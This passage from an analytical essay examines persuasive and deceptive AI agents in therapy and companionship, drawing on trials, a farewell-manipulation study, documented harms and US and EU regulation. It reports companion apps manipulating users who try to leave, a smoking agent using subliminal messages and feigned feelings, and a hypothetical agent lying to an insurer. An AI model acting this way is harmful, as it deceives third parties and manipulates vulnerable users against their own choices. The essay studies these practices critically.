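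A loyal agent must give its user an accurate account of the negotiation, which Pan's agents often failed to do. But the buyers' agents could fix the auction and still be loyal to their users, so the owner needs protection that doesn't depend on whom the agents serve.

A harder case is a patient's agent that exaggerates his symptoms to an insurer's program because the program keeps denying coverage for treatment he needs. No one at the insurer reads the claim, and the denial may be unjust. Still, other policyholders may pay for the lie, and the patient's next doctor may find a false diagnosis in his records. The agent should first appeal to a human at the insurer, and the insurer should have someone available to review the appeal.

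## Therapy agents as partners who persuade

A therapy agent may pressure or mislead a patient for his own sake, whereas an agent that exaggerates his symptoms to his insurer misleads an outsider on his behalf. *Agent-Oriented Captology for Medical Informatics* (Barbat, Zamfirescu and Costache, 2000) described an early example of a therapy agent, a prototype that tried to get people to stop smoking. It appeared on the smoker's computer as a soberly dressed middle-aged man, who used emotional pictures as well as graphs linking cigarettes to disease. When a smoke detector plugged into the computer picked up smoke, the agent interrupted whatever program was running to give a warning, and it showed disappointment if the smoker had lit up. It also flashed "DON'T SMOKE" on the screen, sometimes too briefly for the smoker to notice.

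Barbat and colleagues considered the aim ethically uncontroversial and the subliminal message the only controversial part. Their compromise was to show the same message openly as well. The smoker then knew what the hidden message was but not when it appeared, so he couldn't choose each time whether to go along with it.

The agent's simulated disappointment deserved more debate than it got. Barbat and colleagues recommended simulated feelings to make an agent more credible, alongside accurate graphs that users could inspect. A graph gives the smoker a reason to believe the agent, but a sad face doesn't, because the program can display one whether or not its advice is good. The paper reports no results from smokers, so we don't know whether any of this worked.

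### The working alliance

In psychotherapy, the "working alliance" is the trust between a therapist and client who work as a team toward a shared result. The standard questionnaire for measuring it has three parts. Bond is how much they like and trust each other, task is whether they agree on what to do, and goal is whether they agree on what the therapy should achieve. In many kinds of therapy, clients tend to have better results when the alliance is stronger.

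An agent can build a bond with a client fairly simply, by asking how he is, sympathising with the answer, remembering it the next day, making small talk and jokes, and arranging the next meeting. A client who trusts the agent will probably tell it more and try more difficult things on its advice. But the agent can also use what he tells it to pressure him, and he may find it harder to refuse or leave.

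In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore and Picard tested these means in a month-long trial with 101 people who wanted to exercise more. One group spoke daily with Laura, an animated adviser that used all these means. A second group had a version of Laura without the social behaviour, and a third had no agent. All three received progress charts and educational pages.

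| Measure | Sociable Laura | Plain Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Bond near the end, out of 7 | 4.64 | 4.33 |
| Liking for Laura, out of 7 | 5.21 | 4.61 |
| Chose a sentimental goodbye | 69% | 35% |
| Days a week with over 30 minutes' activity, final week | 6.22 | 6.25 |

The sociable version made people fonder of Laura than the other version did, but no more active. Among the least active participants, those with either version exercised 5.66 days a week, compared with 3.36 for those with no agent. Two weeks after the programme ended, 63% of all participants were no more active than at the start, and activity had fallen most in the sociable group. Three people from that group pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running.

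Schulman and Bickmore's *Persuading Users through Counseling Dialogue with a Conversational Agent*, a later experiment with 47 people, found that an agent was less effective at changing attitudes to exercise when it made small talk first. People who felt closer to the agent thought better of its arguments but didn't change their attitudes more. One short conversation may not be enough to form an alliance. Still, in both studies the bond affected what people thought of the agent more than what they did about exercise. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a 2026 survey, found that people who reported a stronger alliance also used their chatbot more often, though it could not establish which caused which.

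### Pretended care

Bickmore then tested Laura with more vulnerable people. In *It's just like you talk to a friend*, Bickmore, Caruso and colleagues gave pedometers to 21 patients with an average age of 74, most of whom had low reading literacy. Ten of them also had Laura at home for two months. Their daily steps rose by about 411 each week, compared with 84 for those without Laura. Loneliness did not fall among those who had Laura. One participant went away for a weekend and began to feel bad about "Laura, stuck in that box".

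Critics object that such a program deceives people about whether it cares. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, whom Lazar (2016) quotes, watched a bereaved woman in a nursing home confide in the robot seal Paro, and warned that people experience "pretend empathy as though it was the real thing". *In the Hands of Machines* (Sparrow, 2006) argues that it is unethical to substitute robots for genuine social interaction in the care of older people.

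*Ethical Issues in Using Relational Agents for Older Adults* (Bickmore, 2005) offers rebuttals to such objections. In the report on the trial, Bickmore and colleagues point out that Laura regularly reminded users that she was a computer character, and that users mostly placed her somewhere between a machine and a person. They also argue that any program that uses language will convey some attitude, so no such program can be neutral. A student in the earlier trial didn't know whether Laura had feelings but concluded that "it worked for me and I'm happy".

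This is a good defence of ordinary politeness. "I'm sorry to hear that" is a convention that requires nothing from the listener. A program that tells the user it needs him is different, because he can meet that claimed need only by staying. The smoking agent's disappointment falls between these cases. It would be acceptable if the smoker had asked for a character that reacts to his lapses, and harder to defend if he felt he had let someone down. The trial also doesn't support using Laura as a replacement for company.

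Santa Clara University's *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit* would allow care robots to deceive older people only in very restricted situations and in their best interests. Little would be lost by applying this restriction to feigned feelings, since people liked Laura even though she reminded them what she was.

### What the trials of therapy agents show

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a language-model program for therapy, and trained it on dialogues written by experts. Their trial randomly assigned 210 adults to Therabot or a waiting list. All had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average among users with depression, and that these users rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients rate theirs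 with human therapists.

The 51% overstates what Therabot contributed, because people on the waiting list improved too. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, depression scores on a 27-point scale fell by 7.9 points after eight weeks with Therabot and by 4.2 points on the waiting list. The difference of 3.7 points is still a real benefit. The trial also tested Therabot under supervision. Staff read every message after Therabot had sent it, and they stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

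Later studies are weaker or less favorable. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 users of a model made by Slingshot AI, the lead author's employer. Average symptoms fell substantially within ten weeks, but 57.2% of users belonged to a group that did not respond. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the product, as it did for people on the Therabot waiting list.

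*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) assigned 147 adults to three weeks of a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or nothing. Both programs reduced depression by a similar, moderate amount on one scale, but neither had a significant effect on a second depression scale, on anxiety or on well-being. The therapy app did not do significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure. The trial was too small to prove that the two are equally good, and it excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

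Older therapy chatbots have had similar results. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds short-term relief from depression but mixed results for anxiety. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) point out in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* that evidence on lasting effects remains limited.

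None of these trials compared an honest agent with one that applied pressure, feigned feelings or withheld facts. The trials are therefore evidence that therapy agents can help, but not that the agents need such methods.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance, and many people also use them for emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six apps do when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged a few messages and then said it was leaving. Two researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

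In five of the six companion apps, 37.4% of replies to a user's goodbye were emotionally manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, which shows that a supportive agent can let people leave without manipulating them. Commercial incentives probably explain part of the difference, but six apps are too few to prove it, and Chai carries advertising yet had the lowest rate of the five. Some of the characters may also be written as clingy.

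De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. They varied the chatbot's reply at random:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
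| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The hint kept people writing by making them curious. Several of the other replies did so partly by making them angry. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. In a sample of those who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, often politely. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

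Guilt may matter more in a real relationship. These participants had known the chatbot for 15 minutes, while the woman who worried about Laura had known her for weeks.

The most effective tactic, the hint, may not drive users away either. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to other people, the pleading and the grabbing made them more willing to leave the app and warn others. The hint had neither effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

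### Documented harms

Each kind of product has been involved in serious incidents. The best-known case among purpose-built agents involved Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people seeking help. The association withdrew Tessa in 2023 after it gave users advice on losing weight.

The most serious cases involving companion apps concern suicide. A Belgian man died in 2023 after weeks of conversation with a character on Chai. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character Technologies over his death, and the company agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. Changes to a companion app can also hurt its users. De Freitas and colleagues note that users described something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature.

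People use general chatbots for therapy, although they were not designed for it. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

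A lawsuit is an allegation, and a conversation with a chatbot before a death doesn't prove that the chatbot contributed to it, because people who are already suicidal may turn to chatbots. But trials can't rule out such harms. In the Therabot trial, 106 people received the chatbot, and even if a harm never occurred among them, its true rate could still be almost 3%. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that such programs can endanger people in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

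### Pushing people for their own good

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own benefit. Bickmore and colleagues hold that an agent respects a user's autonomy if the user is free to use it or not and free to ignore its advice, if its main role is to inform, and if it uses "appropriate amounts of persuasion" only when the user is clearly making an unhealthy decision. The two freedoms protect the user less once a bond has formed, since someone can be free to leave and still feel unable to. The last condition doesn't specify how much persuasion is appropriate or who decides.

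Prior consent answers much of this. Suppose a smoker tells his agent on Sunday to argue with him whenever he wants a cigarette. When it does so on Friday, it is carrying out his decision, much as the sailors did when they kept Ulysses tied to the mast. But his consent covers only what he understood, so the agent should tell him on Sunday which methods it will use, such as blunt warnings, reminders of his own reasons or a show of disappointment. He could even agree to Barbat's hidden messages, provided he could later inspect a record of what the program showed him.

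On Friday, however, he may say "stop", and he is the same person with the same rights. He couldn't change his mind if the agent always followed Sunday's instruction, but that instruction would be useless if Friday's always overrode it. A sensible arrangement would settle this in advance. For example, the agent could make one more argument and ask him to wait ten minutes, then leave him alone, so he would lose only ten minutes if it had misjudged him. He could cancel the whole arrangement the next morning, when the craving had passed.

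Without such an instruction, an agent might still appeal to a client's considered goals to justify acting against his present wishes. John Stuart Mill thought it right to hold back a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. This argument depends on the man not knowing about the danger. A smoker usually knows that smoking is dangerous, so the example supports informing him but not tricking him.

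Craving sometimes distorts a choice as badly as ignorance does, which could be an argument for stronger methods. But an agent can't easily distinguish a craving from a change of mind, such as a decision to put off quitting until after a divorce. It can instead ask again when the person is calm. The person's probable gratitude later doesn't justify stronger methods either, because an agent that can change what people want may also produce the gratitude.

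Some clients are too unwell to consent, but depression alone doesn't take away a person's capacity to decide. Under English law, for instance, capacity means being able to understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice, and it is assessed separately for each decision. A depressed man may be able to choose between two treatments but be unable to weigh a claim that nobody would miss him.

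It would be dangerous to let an agent use stronger methods because it has judged that a client lacks capacity. The less able the client is to resist, the less the agent should rely on persuasion and the sooner it should bring in a clinician or someone he trusts. If he is in immediate danger, the agent may press him hard to contact a crisis line, as a stranger would. Therabot offered emergency contacts at the press of a button, and its researchers had staff ready to step in.

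There is often no clinician to bring in. Dartmouth reports that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. This shortage is a strong reason to let agents offer exercises, information and company to people who would otherwise get nothing, but a much weaker reason to let agents pressure or deceive those people without supervision.

Withholding facts is easier to justify than lying. Castelfranchi's doctor kept quiet about side effects, and some countries' laws allow a narrower form of this, letting doctors withhold information that would itself cause serious harm. A client could ask a therapy agent in advance not to mention relapse rates. If he later asks about them directly, the agent should answer or admit that it is withholding information. A comforting lie would be worse, because the treatment depends on his trust in the agent.

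### When engagement pays

All these permissions assume that the agent pursues the client's goal. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, and longer use helps with each. The session example showed that a reward for every session serves the client only up to a point.

A company may honestly miss that point. Hull and colleagues found that users who engaged more had better outcomes, which suggests that engagement helps. But people who are improving may also be more willing to continue, while those the program doesn't help drop out. Even if sessions help on average, that doesn't show that the next one will.

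In the farewell experiment, the hint kept people for about 82 seconds longer than a friendly goodbye did. That is not a serious wrong to any one of them, but for an app with a million goodbyes a day it would add up to nearly 23,000 extra hours of use daily, so even a small effect can be worth having. A system that learned from engagement could find such a hint without anyone suggesting it, just as Williams's models learned from approval to encourage harmful wishes. The agent would then be working against the person who is trying to leave while presenting itself as a friend.

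Paying for recovery would remove this conflict but could create another. Depression scores come from the client's own answers to a questionnaire. An agent rewarded for lower scores could persuade him that he feels better, or persuade him to answer as if he did. Someone other than the agent and its maker should therefore measure the results.

Bickmore and Picard considered weaning people off Laura, an exercise coach, by gradually spacing out the conversations, then remarked that there might be no reason to stop using a cheap automated system. That may be true of an exercise coach, but a client who can't manage without a therapy agent has only partly recovered.

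### The rules in force

In the United States, most of the specific rules come from the states:

| State | In force since | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI and label advertising, and generally may not sell users' health information |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not offer or present AI as a provider of professional mental health care |
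| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not leave therapeutic conversation to AI |
| New York | November 2025 | Companion apps must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users at least every three hours that they are not human |
| California | January 2026 | Companion apps must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be minors to take breaks |

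Illinois addresses the lack of clinical judgement most directly, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. But its law regulates services by what they claim to be. It exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so a companion app can comfort a depressed user as long as it doesn't call this treatment. A product like Therabot appears to be barred even if a clinician reads every message. The law may therefore block the products with the best evidence and leave people with untested ones.

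The California and New York laws focus on crises and on making sure users know that the companion is a machine. Laura's users knew this and still grew attached to her. An early version of the California bill would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavier use, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The final law lets people sue if a violation injures them. A separate California law prohibits AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence.

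The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to treat a disease as a medical device, and its makers must generally show that it is safe and effective. When the agency's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, it had not authorised any generative AI device for that use. The FDA generally doesn't enforce its device requirements for low-risk products that promote general wellness. So a company that promises "support" can avoid having to produce the evidence it would need if it promised to treat depression, even if the same people use the product for the same reasons.

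None of these American rules stops a company from rewarding an adult's agent for every session, and they do little about a companion chatbot that pleads with an adult to stay. Consumer protection law might apply to the worst cases. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into how seven companies test and make money from companion chatbots, with a focus on children and teenagers.

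The European Union's AI Act addresses methods more directly. It bans AI that manipulates people or exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely. Its recitals add that these bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. Under this exception, a smoker could probably receive hidden messages as part of a clinic's treatment if he had agreed to them. An employer who installed the same program on the smoker's computer without asking could not rely on the exception, but the ban would apply only if the messages were likely to do the smoker significant harm.
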